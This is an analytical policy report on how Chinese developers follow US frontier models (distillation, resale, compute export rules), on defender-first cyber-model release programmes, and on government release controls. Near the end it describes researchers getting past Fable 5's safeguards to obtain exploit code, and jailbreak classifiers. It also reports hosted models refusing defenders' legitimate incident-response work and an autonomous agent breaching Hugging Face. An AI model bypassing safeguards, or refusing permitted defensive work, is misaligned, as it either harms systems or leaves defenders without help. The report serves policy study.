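An ownership rule works only if the seller knows who the customer is, and resellers make that hard to find out. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax ran its own reselling service through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, allegedly bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors.

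An intermediary's customers can use the original model, which is usually better than a distilled imitation, but only until the provider notices. They get no copy to study, modify or keep. Some may not know which model they are using. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic believes one of those customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with requests from an IT operator handling data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry.

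Anthropic also found a Russian-speaking operator using Claude to spy on Ukrainian and other European governments, and disrupted the operation. It considers the case consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state.

A provider can limit this channel by checking who its customers are. Anthropic can now require identity verification when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. Checking every customer would catch more resellers but would probably also put off some legitimate customers.

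### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets much the same thing as someone who downloads open weights, but the stolen model may be the developer's best, possibly one it never released. Both still lack the same things, mainly chips and the means to train a successor. Anthropic's accusations against the Chinese companies concern outputs rather than weights, so they are little evidence of how often anyone has stolen a frontier model.

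Keeping the weights on the developer's own computers reduces the risk of theft, because every partner or government with its own copy is another place to steal from. Export law adds little protection. The AI diffusion rule would have controlled model weights, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, chose not to enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A licence requirement might keep a company from storing weights in a badly protected data centre abroad, but it would do little to deter thieves, who would ignore it.

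### Developing a model independently

A rival that develops its own model also gains the experience it needs to build the next one. No deployment decision can prevent this. At most, a developer can reveal less about what is possible and how it achieved its results.

Computing power is the scarcest input for Chinese developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chinese-made chips don't yet make up the difference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

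Chinese developers have nevertheless done well with relatively little computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its much more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, over eleven times as many. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on the index. Some of that efficiency may come from distillation, so the comparison may overstate what Chinese laboratories could achieve alone.

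### How far behind the followers are

Three organisations have published lag measurements and stated their methods. Epoch AI used its index and some narrower tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers cyber skills, and CAISI assessed both general and cyber skills.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models with the overall frontier, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
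| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, country comparison | Chinese with US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with earlier US models | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open with closed models, on reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
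| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open with closed models, on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

For its May estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The time since that date is that day's lag, and Epoch averaged these lags. The test favors open models, because Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations.

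The estimated lag depends on whether a follower must beat the older model's score or only match it within the margin of error. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, more than GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but less than Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, 18 November 2025). If a follower must beat the older score, K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. But the margins of error are wide, so under the looser test K2.6 may count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or an even later model. Over the whole period, requiring a higher score raises Epoch's average lag from four months to six.

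AISI gave the models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from February, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older than itself. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few of them. Its internal tests in 2025 found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

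CAISI combined its test results in a statistical model that accounts for task difficulty. On that basis, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 near GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in general ability and near Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber skills.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different sets of models. Epoch's country comparison can include Chinese models that aren't open, while its open-weight figures also include American and European models. Meta's Llama was an important open model in the earlier years, which is probably one reason the open-weight lag up to October 2025 is shorter than the Chinese lag.

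The choice of test matters at least as much. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on competition mathematics problems, and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On a private software test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. Z.AI had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that no model could have seen in training.

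Developers can tune a model to public tests, and Epoch suspects that open-model developers do this more aggressively. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models' performance and make the gap look larger than it is.

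All these figures also measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now, not how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. scaling01 distinguishes these two gaps in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The difference between them was especially large in mid-2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had ever seen, and AISI warned that its four-to-seven-month figure did not predict whether open models would repeat them. On ExploitBench, which tests turning known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57% in CAISI's evaluation.

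Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, too late to be covered in either of the two government reports published around then, and announced that it would publish the weights at the end of the month. The blogger scaling01 wrote that K3's test results had made the American lead less clear. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of much of the coding and multi-step work that had made Anthropic's revenue grow rapidly.

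Those doubts had weakened by late November, when Tom's Hardware reported that the updated Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The index had recently changed its tests, which may explain some of the gap. Epoch also revised its index in November, which complicates comparisons with its May estimate. Of the estimates Tom's Hardware collected, the one of three to six months for open models came from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, in September. The nine-month estimate is a projection with no stated method, so it deserves much less weight.

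These measurements don't show how the follower caught up. A six-month lag could reflect independent research or distillation. They also don't show how widely a state could use a model, which depends on the state's chips and the price of running the model. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can make 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.6 may accept a weaker model, at least for attacks where failure goes unpunished.

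### The rule on overseas computing

Chinese developers that couldn't buy the best American chips could still rent them abroad. Since October 2023, rules from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but they didn't expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, though BIS now claims that the 2023 ban always covered such services.

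Since 19 November 2026, the US has required a licence when advanced chips will give a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent access to large amounts of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule applies worldwide, counts linked data centres together and covers access through intermediaries. It can also apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre. A data centre can't avoid the rule by training a model itself and supplying it to a Chinese customer, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Shipments of advanced chips to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries now also need licences, with some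 exceptions.

If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and a training run uses 40% of that, 750 chips would need about seven months for the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch estimates for Kimi K2.5. A company below the threshold could still run experiments and train smaller models, but a much larger flagship model would take impractically long.

The rule, like Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-owned companies, depends on sellers finding out who ultimately controls a customer. Suppliers must ask the data centres about their customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

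### What is delaying the Chinese models

The main evidence of delays comes from a Business Times report of 26 November. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. One unnamed source attributed part of the delay to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected that losing all its overseas computing would stretch the usual six months between its major releases to twelve or more, which might delay Kimi K4 until mid-2027. Another source said distillation safeguards had also slowed Moonshot.

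Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two barriers affect different stages of development. Distillation mainly supplies data for post-training, which refines an existing model, so defences against it should slow intermediate releases first. Limits on computing should mostly affect pretraining, the huge initial run behind each new flagship. The distinction is sensible, but the reported delays don't fully fit it. GLM-5.5 is a flagship, yet the source partly blamed distillation safeguards for its delay, and Z.AI still released GLM-5.4, an intermediate model, on 23 November.

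The rule took effect only 11 days before the end of November, the month in which Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. The rule can therefore explain little of the missed release date, unless data centres pulled out early. Some deals did collapse around then. The Information reported that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

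The distillation safeguards came earlier, but they had no visible effect on Moonshot's release dates through July 2026. Kimi K2 appeared in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July, on the usual six-month schedule. The safeguards may have made the models worse without delaying them, or may have started to work only after K3.

The delays may have other causes. GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as GLM-5.4, and a jump of that size can delay a project without foreign interference. The people who described the delays are anonymous, and a company running late may prefer to blame Washington or Anthropic. A wider gap in test scores wouldn't settle the question either, because American developers have also been moving quickly.

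Comparing companies could eventually separate the causes. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on its chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall much further behind than the others during 2027, computing limits are probably the main cause. If all four fall behind by similar amounts, distillation defences become a more plausible explanation, although weak Huawei chips could produce the same pattern. Chan expects the gap with the leading American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the move to domestic chips could eventually make Chinese developers harder to cut off.

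## Whom a restricted release delays

If other developers need months to match a frontier model, its developer can use that time to give the model to people who defend computer systems. They could then find and fix dangerous flaws before attackers get a comparable tool. Whether this works depends on whom the restriction delays. A foreign intelligence service may have other ways to get the capability, but a small hospital probably doesn't.

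### Why defenders might need a head start

An attacker who finds a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets someone break in, only has to write code that exploits it. A defender has to find the same flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry average of about 63 days to fix a flaw. If both sides have equally good tools, the attacker tends to finish first.

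The usual remedy is coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details later, normally after 90 days. This protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026), security researcher Himanshu Anand declared the 90-day policy dead in May 2026. He described ten unrelated researchers finding the same bug within six weeks, and AI turning a patch into a working exploit in 30 minutes.

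If keeping individual flaws secret no longer gives defenders enough time, a developer can hold back the model that finds those flaws. Landolt and colleagues argue that releasing a new model to everyone on the same day speeds up both attackers and defenders, but attackers still need less time to do their work. Releasing it to defenders first lets them use the new model while attackers still use the old one.

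The main objection, from Commey, is that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get the capability. A state agency may have several other ways, while a volunteer who maintains popular software usually has none, so a restriction could delay the volunteer more than the agency.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), participants would use the model for defensive work and share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million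 output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people, and expects many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

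Anthropic then widened access in stages. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with blocks on cyber work that could be used for attack as well as defence. In August it let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't prompt the model directly, which makes it harder to ask for an attack.

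Since October there have been three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* limits individual researchers to the lowest. Glasswing members are moving to the highest, and the US government helps to review new applicants for it. Anthropic may refuse an organisation whose identity it can't verify, or one that a government might force to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

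The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group in a private online chat accessed Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment on launch day. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

### Daybreak

OpenAI launched Daybreak on 11 May, less than five weeks after Glasswing. Daybreak offered three levels of access: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with fewer restrictions for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised teams that test systems by attacking them. Launch partners included Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and Oracle, and any organisation could ask OpenAI for a scan of its code. In June OpenAI moved to a full release of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders, according to *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* (Mascellino, 2026).

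By then, Mythos Preview had almost no lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert-level hacking exercises and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in two. Anthropic therefore could not have kept the capability scarce for long on its own, although OpenAI also restricted the most permissive version of its model.

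In August OpenAI split the programme in two. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* reports that Daybreak Blue gives a wider group access to general models for tasks such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for finding and validating flaws, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. CyberScoop reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of requests in one comparison, against 1.5% for the general model GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals probably account for most of that gap, since Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes the specialised model as less likely to refuse risky tasks.

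OpenAI has since offered defenders $1 billion in credits, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. The capability that prompted the restriction has also grown. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* that Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" rating in September, which applies to models that can independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems.

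These programmes also affect competition among security companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were in both programmes from the start. A smaller security company that was in neither would have had to compete with them using weaker models.

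### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to the progress report on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Early access clearly helped Mozilla, which had the staff to fix what it found, though the two searches weren't a controlled comparison.

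Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, shows a different picture. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself and published these figures for high- and critical-severity flaws:

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, with severity estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Carefully assessed, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
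| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched about 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance counts flaws of every severity and gets about 6%, or 97 patches for 1,596 reports. Both shares are probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic could miss fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

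Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this pace largely to the companies fixing their own code. Open-source projects would have benefited more from having more people to check and repair the code than from a longer period of exclusive access to Mythos. According to a Fortune article (2026), AI can find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders may be left exposed.

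### Defenders outside the programmes

Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By June, Glasswing had admitted about 200. Its benefits extend beyond those participants, since a patch to the Linux operating system protects everyone who installs it. Security companies can also use the models on behalf of customers who lack access. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes services in which trained staff operate the model and the customer receives the results.

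Shared patches help an organisation less when it is already under attack. In July an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Commey, the company's response team first tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, but they refused requests containing real attack code. The team then examined more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told ITPro that Daybreak Blue closes this gap.

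Restrictions did hinder a defender in this case, but the obstacle was the safeguards on hosted models rather than a refusal to admit Hugging Face to a programme. Commey warns that the case doesn't show that publishing weights would have prevented the attack. How often restrictions hinder defenders is unknown. Foreign defenders may also not qualify for access at all, even in allied countries.

### A model of who has to wait

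Commey compares four policies for a model that already exists:

- controlled access through the developer
- a defender-first window, followed by open weights with safeguards
- immediate open weights with safeguards
- immediate open weights with minimal restrictions

While a model is restricted, sophisticated adversaries such as states can look for a substitute. Ordinary defenders can too, but usually with fewer resources. More opportunistic attackers appear when access is cheap and easy.

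Under controlled access, the adversary finds a substitute at a constant yearly rate λ and defenders find one at a constant yearly rate *d*, so their waiting times are exponential, with averages of 1/λ and 1/*d* years. Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 and 0.70 give average waits of about 13 months for the adversary and 17 months for defenders.

A year of access counts for less the later it comes. With a discount rate of ρ, the expected discounted time that the adversary has the capability is

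(1/ρ) · λ/(λ + ρ).

The same formula applies to defenders, with *d* in place of λ. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, the formula gives 2.09 years for the adversary and 1.90 for defenders, out of a possible 2.86, so the adversary's advantage is only about two months. The result increases with λ or *d*, so restriction gives the adversary an advantage in access exactly when λ is greater than *d*.

That condition doesn't settle whether to publish the model. At the same rates, the adversary has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, so immediate release adds 39 percentage points to its chance of having the capability at that point. Release adds 50 points for defenders and nearly 100 for an opportunistic attacker with practically no other route. A release that does little for a foreign state could therefore still arm many petty criminals.

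Defenders can also find substitutes much faster than the adversary, as in one of Commey's counterexamples, where release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to the adversary as to defenders. If a state already has an adequate substitute, restriction does not affect that state's capability, and only preventing other misuse or lasting damage can justify the restriction.

### When broad release wins

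Commey derives a threshold for the simplest version of the model, in which harm is proportional to capability. Controlled access prevents only the harm the adversary would have done before finding a substitute. That is a share ρ/(λ + ρ) of the discounted harm it would do with the model from the first day, or 27% (0.35/1.30) at the illustrative rates.

The other side of the comparison is everything else that release changes. It helps defenders and other users, but it also enables opportunistic misuse, and nobody can recall published weights. Let *g* be the net value of these other effects, as a share of the same total harm. Broad release wins if *g* exceeds ρ/(λ + ρ), or equivalently if λ is above

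λ* = ρ(1 − *g*)/*g*.

If *g* is 0.4, λ* is 0.525, so release is better when the adversary's average wait for a substitute is shorter than about 23 months. If *g* is 0.2, λ* is 1.4 and the average wait must be under about 9 months. Some values of *g* have no threshold. If *g* is zero or negative, because misuse outweighs the benefits, control is better however quickly the adversary would find a substitute. If *g* is 1 or more, release is better even if the adversary would never find one.

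Advocates of openness therefore have to show both that China will soon have a similar model and that release does more good than harm apart from its effect on China.

### How long a useful window lasts

A defender-first window gives a real head start only if the selected defenders have deployed their protection before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. If μ is the defenders' deployment rate and τ the length of the window in years, the probability is

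μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^−(μ + λ)τ).

The first factor is the chance that defenders finish before the adversary if time is unlimited. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes. With μ = 2.5, deployment takes 4.8 months on average. The first row of the table uses Commey's illustrative λ of 0.95, and the last column doubles μ to 5.

| Adversary's average wait | Three-month window | One-year window | Three months, defenders twice as fast |
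|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months (λ = 0.95) | 42% | 70% | 65% |
| 6 months (λ = 2) | 38% | 55% | 59% |
| 3 months (λ = 4) | 31% | 38% | 50% |

Extending the window from three months to a year helps a lot against the slow adversary. Extending it further adds almost nothing, because even an endless window gives only 72%. Doubling the speed of deployment helps more against the fast adversary than any extension. Because open-source patches are backlogged, developers could probably gain more by paying for repairs than by delaying the public release, at least if rivals are catching up quickly.

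The published figures don't give μ. Anthropic reported that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that excludes the time before disclosure and the time users took to install the fix. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Commey's model includes neither queues of this kind nor leaks from selected recipients.

The six-month row is close to the lags observed for open-weight models, but Commey warns against treating a lag as the time an adversary must wait for a model, because a state may, for example, get access before the model is public.

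A more serious problem for the geopolitical question is that λ in the model doesn't change when a developer restricts an AI system. Adversaries choose how hard to look for a substitute, but being excluded doesn't make them look harder. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, cited China's exclusion from Glasswing when he called for a Chinese Mythos. If exclusion leads a state to invest more, λ rises and the window becomes less useful. Publicity about the AI system could have much the same effect, so a restriction might delay adversaries longer if it gets little attention.

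### How much depends on the assumptions

Commey also computes a version in which large capability gaps do disproportionate harm. With the illustrative inputs, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years. It scores −1.067 on an artificial welfare scale, only slightly better than immediate open weights with safeguards at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and minimally restricted weights score −1.955. Commey doesn't recommend 1.72 years as the length of a window because it is close to the model's two-year limit.

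The best release policy depends on the level of misuse and the speed of the adversary. Minimally restricted weights do best when there is very little misuse for safeguards to prevent, safeguarded weights when misuse is moderate, and the defender-first window when misuse is higher. Controlled access does best when misuse is severe and the adversary is slow.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Safeguarded weights came out best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities that a policy is right, and they depend heavily on the bounds of the inputs. With narrower bounds, controlled access came out best in only 7.7% of combinations. With wider ones, it did so in 32.3%, compared with 33.4% for safeguarded weights.

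The assumed benefits of openness affected the result more than the adversary's speed did. Raising them lowered controlled access's share from 31.5% to 6.5%, while going from the slowest to the fastest quarter of the range of adversary speeds lowered it from 25.3% to 12.9%. Two people could therefore agree about China's speed and still disagree about a release because they value openness differently.

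All this comes from one author's preprint, and its inputs are assumptions rather than estimates. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated actors need to find a substitute and how many attackers would be enabled only by a public release. The model is useful for working out what an argument about delay needs to show, but not for deciding whether Anthropic should have published Mythos Preview.

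### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that one should judge an open model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do with substitutes. This standard requires showing that criminals can do more harm with the model than without it, not just that they can misuse it. They also point out that easy modification and weak monitoring produce many of an open model's benefits as well as its harms.

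Commey formalises one part of this idea by asking how much a release adds for each group and by when. A marginal-risk assessment that covers only the most capable attackers could miss the opportunists, who gain most from a release. An assessment made on the day of release could miss that a state will soon have a substitute.

DeepSeek's December 2026 policy applies a version of marginal risk by comparing each candidate with the strongest open reference model. But that reference keeps getting stronger. If every developer publishes a model slightly stronger than the last open one, each release may add little risk while the total rises a lot. Marginal risk is therefore more useful for judging whether withholding one model would achieve anything than for judging whether the overall direction is safe.

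### The release-timing game

Landolt and colleagues model the window in more detail, as a game. A developer first chooses how many weeks to keep a new model from attackers. A defender and an attacker then compete over one or more vulnerabilities. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on its AI model. The attacker can also work backwards from a released patch to an exploit.

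No one has measured these success rates. Landolt and colleagues had five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimate them from test results. The estimates imply that, for a single vulnerability with Mythos Preview on both sides, an attacker working from its own discovery needs about seven weeks on average to prepare an exploit, while the defender needs about ten to ship a patch. An attacker with only Claude Opus 4.6 needs about twelve weeks, which gives the defender a roughly even chance of shipping first.

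Landolt and colleagues estimate that with two vulnerabilities, the best defender-first window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per week. With one vulnerability, the best window is typically 12 weeks. When they varied the success rates for four successive model upgrades, a defender-first window was best in 80 to 95% of the draws. The exact length is much less reliable, partly because they had no public data on what delay costs a developer and had to choose a value.

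Those percentages also assume that the attacker stays one model generation behind until the developer ends the window, so it can't steal the new model or get an equivalent from another company. This assumption matters most here, and the percentages don't test it. It amounts to setting Commey's λ to zero. At λ = 0.95, an adversary has about a 65% chance of going 168 days without a substitute. At λ = 4, the chance is about 16%.

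The game has only one defender, who gets the model immediately, so it can't represent the people Commey worries about. Its attacker also wants to do as much damage as possible, whereas a state that uses a flaw for espionage may prefer to stay hidden and exploit it rarely. The frequency of attacks would then be a poor measure of the harm.

Both papers acknowledge that a company's interests can distort its choice. Landolt and colleagues think that a developer may end the window too early, because it bears the cost of delay while others get much of the protection. Commey thinks that a developer may restrict for too long to protect revenue and keep customers dependent, or release too freely to win users and undercut a competitor while other people are harmed by misuse. Which error is more likely probably depends on how the company makes money. A company that can charge selected customers high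 prices has less reason to hurry than one that needs millions of ordinary subscribers.

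## How the United States and China came to control releases

A developer that decides alone when to release a model may release it too early or hold it back too long, and much of the harm from either mistake falls on other people. In 2026 the two countries with the most advanced developers each took over part of that decision. The United States acted first, with Executive Order 14409, which the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the Trump administration, traces to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April. China followed in October, after its companies had narrowed the gap with the leading American models over the summer.

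### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides whether a model scores high enough to be a "covered frontier model". The threshold is also classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

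Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so a company that gave officials the full 30 days and its partners another month would launch publicly about two months after handing the model over.

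The order also requires agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The draft that Trump refused to sign in May was already voluntary, as Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* shows. Some industry officials had pushed to cut its access period from 90 days to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version set the period at 30 days and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

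Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This limits only what officials can do under that section, and they keep any powers they have under other laws, such as export controls. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer couldn't sue on the basis of Section 3(c) alone.

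### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected Glasswing partners. The US government and AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The day after the launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing of frontier models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

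On Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive that immediately barred all foreign nationals from two of its models. The directive applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. It could cover foreigners inside the country because US export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality, so Americans lost access to both models too. The company's older models remained available.

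The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has often sent such letters to American firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, though the government did not publish the letter or its reasons. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

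The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to ChinaTalk, a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was apparently part of the trigger. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration worried more broadly that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse such models.

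### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it argued that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic thought that if a finding like this justified a recall, no developer could launch anything.

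The argument depends on the difference between universal and narrow jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, while a narrow one unlocks something specific. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still obtain only harmless responses. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique had done no more than this.

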